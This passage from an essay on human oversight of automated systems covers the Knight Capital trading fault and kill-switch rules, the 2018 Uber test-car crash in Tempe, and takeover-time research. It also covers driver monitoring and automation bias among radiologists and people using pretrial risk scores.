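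By the time the orders stopped, SMARS had made more than 4 million trades for just 212 parent orders. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Dividing the positions and the eventual loss evenly over the 45 minutes gives an idea of what each delay cost:

| Delay | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
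| 5 seconds | $12 million | $850,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

These figures are averages; the speed of trading probably varied, and the failed repair made the problem worse. At the average rate, a technician's five-minute search for the cause before disconnecting the router would have cost about $50 million.

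### Limits that act before a person can

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account in which the positions accumulated, but had not linked it to any control that could stop the orders. At the average rate, the positions would have exceeded the limit in less than a second. No supervisor could have enforced it by hand, but software that compared each order with the limit before sending it could have.

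US law already required such controls. SEC Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers with direct market access to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, have inappropriate prices or sizes, or appear to be duplicates. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, slightly more than its average loss per minute during the incident, in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

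The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) combines automatic limits on algorithmic trading with a way for people to step in. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must limit the number, price and value of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of markets it can use. "Price collars" automatically block orders outside a set price range. A throttle must disable the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, and only a designated member of staff can turn the system back on. A throttle suits a fault like Power Peg, which kept repeating the same action.

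Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. To cancel the right ones, they must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them, though the function need not be one button connected to every system.

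The kill function cannot reverse completed trades, and Knight had made millions of them by the end. Cancelling orders also does not stop an algorithm from sending new ones, so the rules separately require a way to shut the algorithm down. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate, a five-second delay would have added $12 million of unwanted positions before anyone read the alert. The automatic limits therefore have to contain the damage until a person can decide what to do.

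As with the hard limits on infusion pumps, people have to choose beforehand what to measure and where to set the threshold, and they can choose badly. Knight had capped the difference between an order's price and the market price at 9.5%. According to the SEC, the cap did not apply to the 212 parent orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened. It also would not have prevented erroneous orders when the price moved by less than 9.5%. The router's error was in the number of orders it sent, so a limit on price could do little to stop it.

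Rules have not made firms' pre-trade limits uniform either. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* reports that the EU regulator, ESMA, and national authorities reviewed these controls in 2024 to follow up on a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. In February 2026, ESMA issued a briefing for supervisors on areas where their practices had diverged, including pre-trade controls (ESMA, 2026).

### When stopping is not safe

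Automatic shutdown works well for a machine that is harmless once it stands still. But an aircraft in flight becomes more dangerous if someone cuts its engines or flight computers, and it is safe only after it has landed. Even Knight was not safe as soon as it stopped sending orders, because it still held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions whose value could change at any moment.

McDermid calls the destination in such cases a "minimum risk state". A driverless car may need a few tens of seconds to reach one by pulling over at the roadside. A ship may need several days to get to port, or it can stay where it is until a rescue mission arrives. Of the arrangements the University of York article compares, this is the hardest to justify before use, because the developers must show that the system can keep operating safely despite a fault, including one in its AI components. For an automatic off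 switch, they need only show that it reliably detects unacceptable behaviour, acts in time and shuts the system down safely.

The main task of an aircraft's designers is therefore to provide someone or something else that can fly it. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot and take the controls. A drone with nobody on board needs a remote pilot, and a backup program that can land it if the radio link fails. ISO describes such a transfer as one controller releasing a set of control points and another taking them over, and warns of uncertainty on both sides during the transfer. The transfer is dangerous when the autopilot has disengaged and the pilot does not yet know that she is flying.

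Designers can also let the crew switch off one faulty function and keep the rest. Both crews in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 had such a switch, but it helps only if the crew can identify the fault and fly without that function.

The time condition is also stricter for these systems because the response time includes the whole journey to the safe state. The parts needed for that journey have to keep working until it ends. A ship's backup steering may have to work for days, compared with a second for the stop button on a drill.

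### The dangers of an override

Giving a supervisor an override creates risks, because an attacker could get in through it and the supervisor can use it wrongly, as Knight's technicians did when they removed the new code from the healthy servers. How serious these risks are depends on what the override can do and on what happens if someone uses it needlessly.

The Machinery Regulation limits the supervisor to remotely starting the tractor, stopping it or moving it to safety. The tractor's own control system must perform the safety functions, such as detecting people in its way, even while it carries out her orders. An attacker who took over her console could therefore stop every tractor on the farm, but should not be able to drive one into a person. The regulation also requires that control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks, and that remote-controlled machines respond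 only to signals from the intended control units. An override that let the supervisor switch off obstacle detection would also let an attacker with access to her console switch it off.

It is reasonable to accept mistaken stops when they cost little. Suppose an unnecessary halt would have cost Knight $1 million, while investigating for five minutes with the router running would have cost about $51 million if the fault was real. On average, stopping first is cheaper whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 2%. The $1 million is invented, but even at $10 million the threshold would be only 16%. A sudden halt can also harm other people in the market, which is why EU trading firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions.

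The argument against an override is much stronger for an aircraft. One mistaken or malicious command to shut down the engines could kill everyone on board, so the same calculation would justify the command only if continuing the flight were almost certain to be worse. This is a reason to leave out a remote engine shutdown command and to limit remote intervention to handing over the controls or directing the aircraft to a runway. Some means of intervention is still needed, because an aircraft with a faulty autopilot and no other way to fly it will crash too.

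Protecting an override against misuse can make it too slow. A password or a second person's approval takes time, and at Knight's rate a minute spent finding a colleague would have cost $10 million. The EU trading rules require firms to put much of the protection in place before an emergency. Firms must restrict and monitor who has critical access to their systems, and test their defences against simulated attacks every year. Designers can also make a system harder to restart than to stop. An emergency stop that follows ISO 13850 takes a single press, but restarting the machine takes a deliberate reset and then a separate start command.

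## Can a person who only watches take over in time?

When software is driving a car, the steering wheel and pedals give the person in the driver's seat a quick and familiar way to intervene, but she may not use them in time. The evidence from driving is detailed because test cars record what their software and operators were doing before a crash, and researchers have timed thousands of people taking back control, mostly in simulators.

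### What each level of automation expects of the driver

Car makers and regulators describe automated cars with a scale of six levels from SAE International, an engineering association. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) leaves out systems that only warn the driver, because these do not change what the driver does. The table follows *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

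| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive and monitor |
| 1 | Steers, or accelerates and brakes | Drive and monitor |
| 2 | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Drive and monitor |
| 3 | Handles all the driving until it can no longer operate | Be available to take over on request |
| 4 | Handles all the driving within limited service areas | Nothing |
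| 5 | Handles all the driving on all roads in all conditions | Nothing |

The person's duty changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 she is still the driver, even with her feet off the pedals, according to the SAE chart that the education campaign PAVE (2026) distributes. She has to supervise constantly and correct the car whenever safety requires. At Level 3 she may turn to something else until the car signals her to drive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving* adds that after a rare mechanical failure, she may have to take over without a signal.

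A car's level describes the role that its designers have assigned to the driver. It gives no information about whether she performs it.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

One evening in Tempe, Arizona, a test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo running driving software made by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The software did all the driving on a mapped route, but an operator behind the wheel had to monitor the road and intervene in an emergency, so her duties resembled those of a Level 2 driver.

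The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensors and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) allows a timeline of the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
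| 5.6 | 71 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 72 | Lidar, a laser scanner, detects an unknown object; the software assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown", and between stationary and moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 72 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
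| 1.5 | 70 | Sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 70 | Sees a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer round it; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | 69 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 65 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 63 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

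She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had more than five seconds of data about the pedestrian but could not predict her path, because it discarded the record of where she had been each time it changed its classification of her. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect this.

Uber restricted hard braking because it feared false alarms. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second to check that the hazard was real or to let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards it braked hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to act on it.

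Uber also kept Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking switched off while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Automatic braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and slowed the car to less than 16 km/h before impact in the other three.

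Without these safeguards, only the operator could prevent the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened a lap later. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the pedestrian, and the investigators calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. This estimate looks cautious, because at the braking force police measured there, the car needed only about 21 metres to stop. Based on distance alone,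 the operator could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking.

But even an attentive operator would have had to decide whether the car was going to deal with the pedestrian. Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent. The tablet beside the wheel displayed the route and the car's movement. Unlike an ordinary driver who sees someone in the road and knows that nobody else will brake, the operator of an automated car has to wait for evidence that the car won't, which uses up some of the two to four seconds.

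### What Uber had changed before the crash

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars, and argued that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough. The NTSB agreed that the tablet simplified the task, but found that an operator working alone had more to do than before and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. The operator in the crash also had no colleague beside her who might have seen the pedestrian or told her to put the phone away.

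Uber had a camera pointed at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The true number was probably higher, since Uber usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

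The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her. The NTSB also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a failure to guard against complacency. In the terms used for infusion pumps, the operator had a working capacity to intervene but did not exercise it, and the people who could have discovered this problem in advance were not checking for it.

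### Why watching fails

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on patrol missed signs of submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in half an hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They had nothing else to do and knew exactly what to look for, but Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed roughly one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four during the rest of a two-hour session.

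The person in an automated car has a harder task in one respect, because she may wait hours or days for an event that requires her to act. In research that the NTSB cites, people were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed, so improving the software can make its supervisor less reliable. Investigators use the term "automation complacency" when a person monitors a system less well than she should, typically because it has worked so well.

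Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate, including stepping in when the machine fails. Stepping in requires practised skills and a current picture of the situation, but automation removes the activity that maintains both. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely.

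Mackworth's experiment does not fully explain Tempe. The operator had switched the software on only 19 minutes before the crash, and she was not trying to watch the road when she missed the pedestrian. She had put her phone in place before she set off. The NTSB describes her behaviour as both deliberate distraction and a typical effect of complacency. It can be both, because she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, which could easily make watching a television show seem harmless. Telling operators to concentrate is a weak remedy, because every uneventful trip gives them another reason to think they don't need to.

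### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In each experiment, a car drove itself at Level 2 or higher until a warning or an event on the road required the participant to take over. The takeover time ran from that moment until the participant braked, steered or pressed a button. The experiments produced 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

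The researchers first compared conditions within the same experiment to find out what makes people slower to take over. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Having their eyes closed beforehand added 1.19 seconds, though few experiments tested this. People were 1.00 second faster the second time they took over, which supports Bainbridge's point about practice. Age had no consistent effect.

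They then fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. The model predicts the logarithm of the takeover time, so each factor multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed amount. Holding a device, for example, has a coefficient of 0.231, so it multiplies the time by *e*^0.231, or about 1.26. The baseline in the table is an urgent takeover at Level 3, after an audible request, by someone looking at a screen or book without holding it, with no other traffic to consider. Each of the other rows changes one condition. The last column gives the distance a car covers in that time at 130 km/h.

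| Condition | Takeover time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s | 78 m |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 | 1.62 s | 58 m |
| Nothing else to look at | 1.95 s | 70 m |
| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 s | 93 m |
| No audible request | 2.66 s | 96 m |
| Device in hand | 2.71 s | 98 m |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s | 124 m |

Urgency has the largest effect on takeover time, because people take longer when they have more time. In one experiment, the takeover request came with a 60-second countdown, and participants took 19.8 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against treating a short takeover time as a goal in itself. A driver who first checks her mirrors and adjusts her seat will take longer, but may drive better as a result.

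The averages probably make people look quicker than they would be on the road. They leave out participants who did not respond at all. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so many of them had practised. But people may feel less pressure to hurry in a simulator, and only five of the experiments took place in real cars. The greatest limitation is that crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and someone who has fallen asleep may take far longer than any average. The researchers say their results cannot establish how much time is safe.

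In the urgent situations, the mean was 2.25 seconds. At Tempe, the operator had roughly 1.9 to 2.6 seconds after the bend to begin braking, so an attentive person of average speed might just have braked in time. This gives the NTSB's conclusion some support, but it also means Uber relied on a safeguard that had almost no margin even when it worked.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

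Takeover time measures when a person first acts, which may be before she knows what she should do. She has to perceive the warning, interpret it, choose a response, move her hands and feet to the controls and then use them. In another experiment by Zhang and co-workers, moving the arms from another task to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the warning. A fast takeover may therefore show little more than where the driver's hands were when the warning came.

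In several experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, people who had little time or a demanding task reacted quickly but hazardously, for example by braking or steering violently. An earlier review of 11 studies concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds of warning to take over successfully. Another, of 17 studies, concluded that ten seconds was adequate, although this depends on the driver and the situation. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for oversight help explain why these figures are longer than the average of 2.7 seconds. The driver has causal power as soon as she holds the wheel, but may not have epistemic access until several seconds later.

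At 130 km/h a car travels 36 metres a second, so it covers about 98 metres in the 2.7 seconds of an average takeover. If the driver then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car takes another 82 metres to stop, which makes 180 metres in all. If the driver is holding a phone, the car travels about 48 metres further. In seven seconds, the minimum for a distracted driver in the first of the two reviews, the car covers 253 metres, and in ten seconds 361 metres. To give the driver that much time, the sensors would have to recognise a problem at these distances, but the laser scanner on Uber's test car had a range of little more than 100 metres.

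UN Regulation 157 sets rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take over and keep driving while it waits. If she does not respond, it must slow down and stop, but it normally may not begin this manoeuvre until ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin at once. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for her.

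The car remains responsible for avoiding a crash during the ten seconds, unlike during the two to four seconds at Tempe. Regulation 157 makes the car responsible for preventing the most urgent harms, a guarantee that drivers don't have at Level 2. Under the regulation, the time condition therefore has to hold only for problems that develop slowly enough.

### Watching the driver

If drivers cannot be relied on to watch the road, a driver monitoring system can warn them when they seem inattentive. These systems use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head, or a sensor to detect hands on the wheel. After a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers improve how their cars detect and respond to a driver's lack of engagement.

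Uber installed such a camera after the Tempe crash. The camera sounded a chime when the operator had looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to the operator's supervisor. Uber also returned to two people per car and limited each person's time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

In Tempe, the operator looked down six seconds before impact. If the chime had sounded after three seconds, she would have had three seconds left, and the car needed one to two of those to stop. She would have had only one to two seconds to look up, understand what she saw and brake, which is less than most people need. The chime would have been more useful earlier. Seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, so she would have heard it repeatedly, and her supervisor would have had a reason to call her back before she reached the pedestrian.

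This benefit depends on someone acting on the reports. A private driver has no supervisor, so the car has to make inattention inconvenient enough that the driver watches the road, for example by switching the automation off for the rest of the trip.

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which both require an attentive driver, are the largest test of this approach in the United States. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to better ensure that drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi told the transport secretary in September 2026 that NBC News had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. He asked whether the regulator had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera blocked,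 or with drivers who wore hats or sunglasses to defeat it.

The videos suggest that some drivers can still sleep at the wheel after the recall. Nobody can tell from the videos how often this happens, or whether it happened more before the recall, because the total number of trips is unknown. To measure the effect of monitoring, researchers would need to compare how long drivers look away, and how often they crash, with and without it.

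US regulators have focused more on the software than on the drivers. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026 it escalated another investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, because the system might fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. A driver who cannot see well may depend on that warning to take over in time. In April, according to a headline in Claims Journal, the NTSB said that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety.

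Individual crashes are difficult to interpret. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that the car had apparently been using driver assistance, and that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016. But Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators found the driver had intervened by pressing the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. A camera that checks whether a driver is watching the road offers little protection against the driver pressing the wrong pedal.

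In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths identified from NHTSA's partly redacted records. Knowing that a system was engaged is not enough to establish whether the driver was asleep, looked up too late or, as in Katy, overrode the system.

Designers who rely on monitoring must also decide what the car should do if the driver does not respond. Under Regulation 157, a system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as eye movements or use of the controls, have indicated within the last 30 seconds that she is alert. Once it treats her as unavailable, it warns her, asks her to take over if the warning has had no effect after 15 seconds, and begins to stop at least ten seconds later. Almost a minute can pass between her last sign of attention and the start of the stop, and a car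 at 130 km/h travels about two kilometres in that time. This is acceptable only if the car can drive that distance safely without her, which a Level 2 car, by definition, cannot be trusted to do.

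## Does checking a machine's recommendations amount to control?

Software may give a recommendation to a radiologist reading a mammogram or a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Nothing happens until they decide, and neither has to act within two seconds, so they are in the loop and can intervene in practice. The hard part is knowing whether the software is right. People who approve an AI agent's actions or a military strike face the same difficulty, often with less time.

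### Accepting too much and overriding too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two errors it produces. In an omission error, a person does not recognise that the system has failed, for example when she misses a tumour that the system also missed. In a commission error, she follows a wrong recommendation without considering the evidence against it.

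People also make the opposite mistake and override a machine that is right. One cause is "algorithm aversion", the tendency to forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than another person's. In 2011 Kentucky required courts to use a risk assessment in every decision about pretrial release. Green and Chen report that the software recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. As with the pump alerts that hospital staff overrode, these rates do not show how many overrides were mistakes.

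Rates of agreement are just as hard to interpret, since the software may be right most of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure from an earlier review. Researchers count how often a doctor who first judged a case correctly changes her mind after seeing a wrong suggestion.

### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. It suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

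| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and still got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures may not carry over to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the researchers simulated the system, so the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use. The gap between the columns also includes any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions.

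AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham that used a commercially available system instead. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The software marked suspicious regions but missed the cancer in 14 cases. In those cases the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without the software and 39% with it. With it, their gaze also settled on slightly fewer places per second, and for a slightly shorter time.

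False alarms did not have this effect. In another 14 cases the software marked something although there was no cancer, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of these with AI, compared with 21% without. The scores beside the marks may have reassured them. In one normal mammogram the software rated its marks at only 35% and 10% suspicion; six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, and two did with it. A reader can examine a specific mark, but to find a cancer that the software missed, she has to search the whole image herself. The experiment was small, and two-thirds of its cases had cancer, far more than in real screening, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

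Less experienced readers of medical scans may find an AI's false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without its advice and 7 times out of 30 with it. The very experienced readers chose it 19 times out of 30 both with and without the advice.

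The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong ones if this took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Software may also shorten the time clinicians spend on each case. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that AI support cut the average time for two radiologists to read an examination from 21 seconds to 13. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell by 7%, although their specificity, the share of healthy women they cleared, rose by 28%.

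### Lay people and pretrial risk scores

Green and Chen tested whether people could improve on a risk score. They built the score from the records of 47,141 US felony defendants released before trial. It used age, type of offence and criminal history to estimate the chance that a defendant would be arrested again or fail to appear in court, and was about as accurate as the tools courts use. Green and Chen then recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 25 defendants and estimated the same chance in steps of 10%. A control group saw only the descriptions, and a treatment group also saw the score.

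Participants earned more money for better predictions. If the outcome is 1 when the defendant violates the terms of release and 0 when he does not, then

*reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²*

A prediction of a 30% chance of violation earned 0.91 if the defendant complied and 0.51 if he did not. Green and Chen also measured false positives, which are predictions of a likely violation (using a 50% threshold) for defendants who complied.

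| Who predicted | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped people, but 64% of those who saw it earned less than they would have by copying it, and only 24% earned more. However, the score was not much better than a fixed guess. About 30% of the released defendants in the full data committed a violation, so if the defendants in the experiment were typical, someone who answered "30%" every time would have earned about 0.79.

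The participants could not tell whether to trust their own judgment or the score. Those who were more confident in their own predictions performed worse. Participants' ratings of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to how accurate it had been for the defendants they saw.

They also treated black and white defendants differently. Green and Chen measured the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant as

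*influence = (T − C) / (R − C)*

where *T* and *C* are the average estimates of the treatment and control groups, and *R* is the risk score. If the control group says 40%, the score is 60% and the treatment group says 52%, the influence is 0.6. The average was 0.61, so people gave the score more weight than their own judgment. When the score was higher than the control group's estimate, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants but 0.54 for white defendants. People also went above the score in 30% of their predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race had no direct effect on these departures in the statistical analysis. Participants were reacting to prior arrests and convictions, which black defendants had more of on average, and which the score had already taken into account. They counted the same facts twice.

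### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and provided 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these experiments are mostly about people checking AI output.

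On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

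One of the experiments tested different tasks with the same procedure and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to rely on the machine. If so, checking works best on tasks that people already do well without the machine, and it will become less useful as AI systems overtake people at more tasks.

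Results varied widely between experiments, which the averages don't show. Researchers also chose these tasks for the laboratory, where a wrong answer usually has little consequence for the participant. The analysis excludes work that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, so that the person and the AI handled separate parts. The combination did slightly better than either alone in those experiments (*g* = 0.22), but three is too few to rule out chance.

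### How a checker can add errors

A careful person who checks a good system's recommendations can make the results worse. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A checker catches half of the wrong ones, which leaves 10 errors, but she also wrongly overturns 5% of the 980 right ones, which adds 49. The total is 59 errors, almost three times the 20 there would have been if she had approved everything.

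In general, let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that she detects and *f* the share of right ones that she overturns. If there are only two possible answers, so that overturning a wrong one always makes it right, then

*errors per recommendation = w(1 − d) + (1 − w)f*

and checking reduces errors only if *dw* is greater than *f*(1 − *w*). The next table changes one condition at a time.

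| Change to the example | Errors she leaves | Errors she adds | Total | Total without her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 49 | 59 | 20 |
| She catches all 20 errors | 0 | 49 | 49 | 20 |
| She overturns 0.5% of right recommendations | 10 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| The software is wrong 200 times | 100 | 40 | 140 | 200 |
| A colleague, right nine times in ten, decides every case she wants to overturn | 11 | 5 | 16 | 20 |

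Even a checker who catches every error does more harm than good if she overturns 5% of the right recommendations, because these far outnumber the wrong ones. If she caught only the original 50% of errors, she would have to overturn no more than about 1% of the right recommendations to break even. If she still overturned 5%, her checking would help only if the software were wrong more than 91 times in 1,000. A checker who was useful when a hospital bought its software can therefore become harmful after the software improves, even if her own work doesn't change.

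The total counts all errors equally, but some may be worse than others. If the software's errors are missed cancers and the checker's are unnecessary follow-up examinations, finding 10 cancers may well justify 49 unnecessary examinations. The checker reduces the overall harm if each error she prevents is at least five times as bad as each one she adds.

The example also shows that a checker can exercise control and still make the results less accurate. This checker is ten times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, so her decisions respond to whether the machine is right. If she overturned right and wrong recommendations equally often, her approval would be unrelated to their quality, and she would have no control over errors.

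### Evidence that people do catch mistakes

Experiments with lay people may make human checking look less effective than it is. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) warns that people recruited online are not representative of experts and make predictions rather than real decisions. Expertise and a familiar task seem to matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without, and in all four the participants were experts doing a task that fitted their work. Three other studies of experts doing such tasks did find the bias, but it was much weaker. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment are a notable exception.

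Staff have also caught faulty scores in real use. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a US child-welfare hotline whose workers used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Workers followed the recommendation less often in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could also judge the case from the caller's account, independently of the score.

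In medicine, the strongest favourable result comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The trial involved 105,934 women, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Normally two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

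*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Some of these cancers might never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them is not enough to show a benefit. The final results therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

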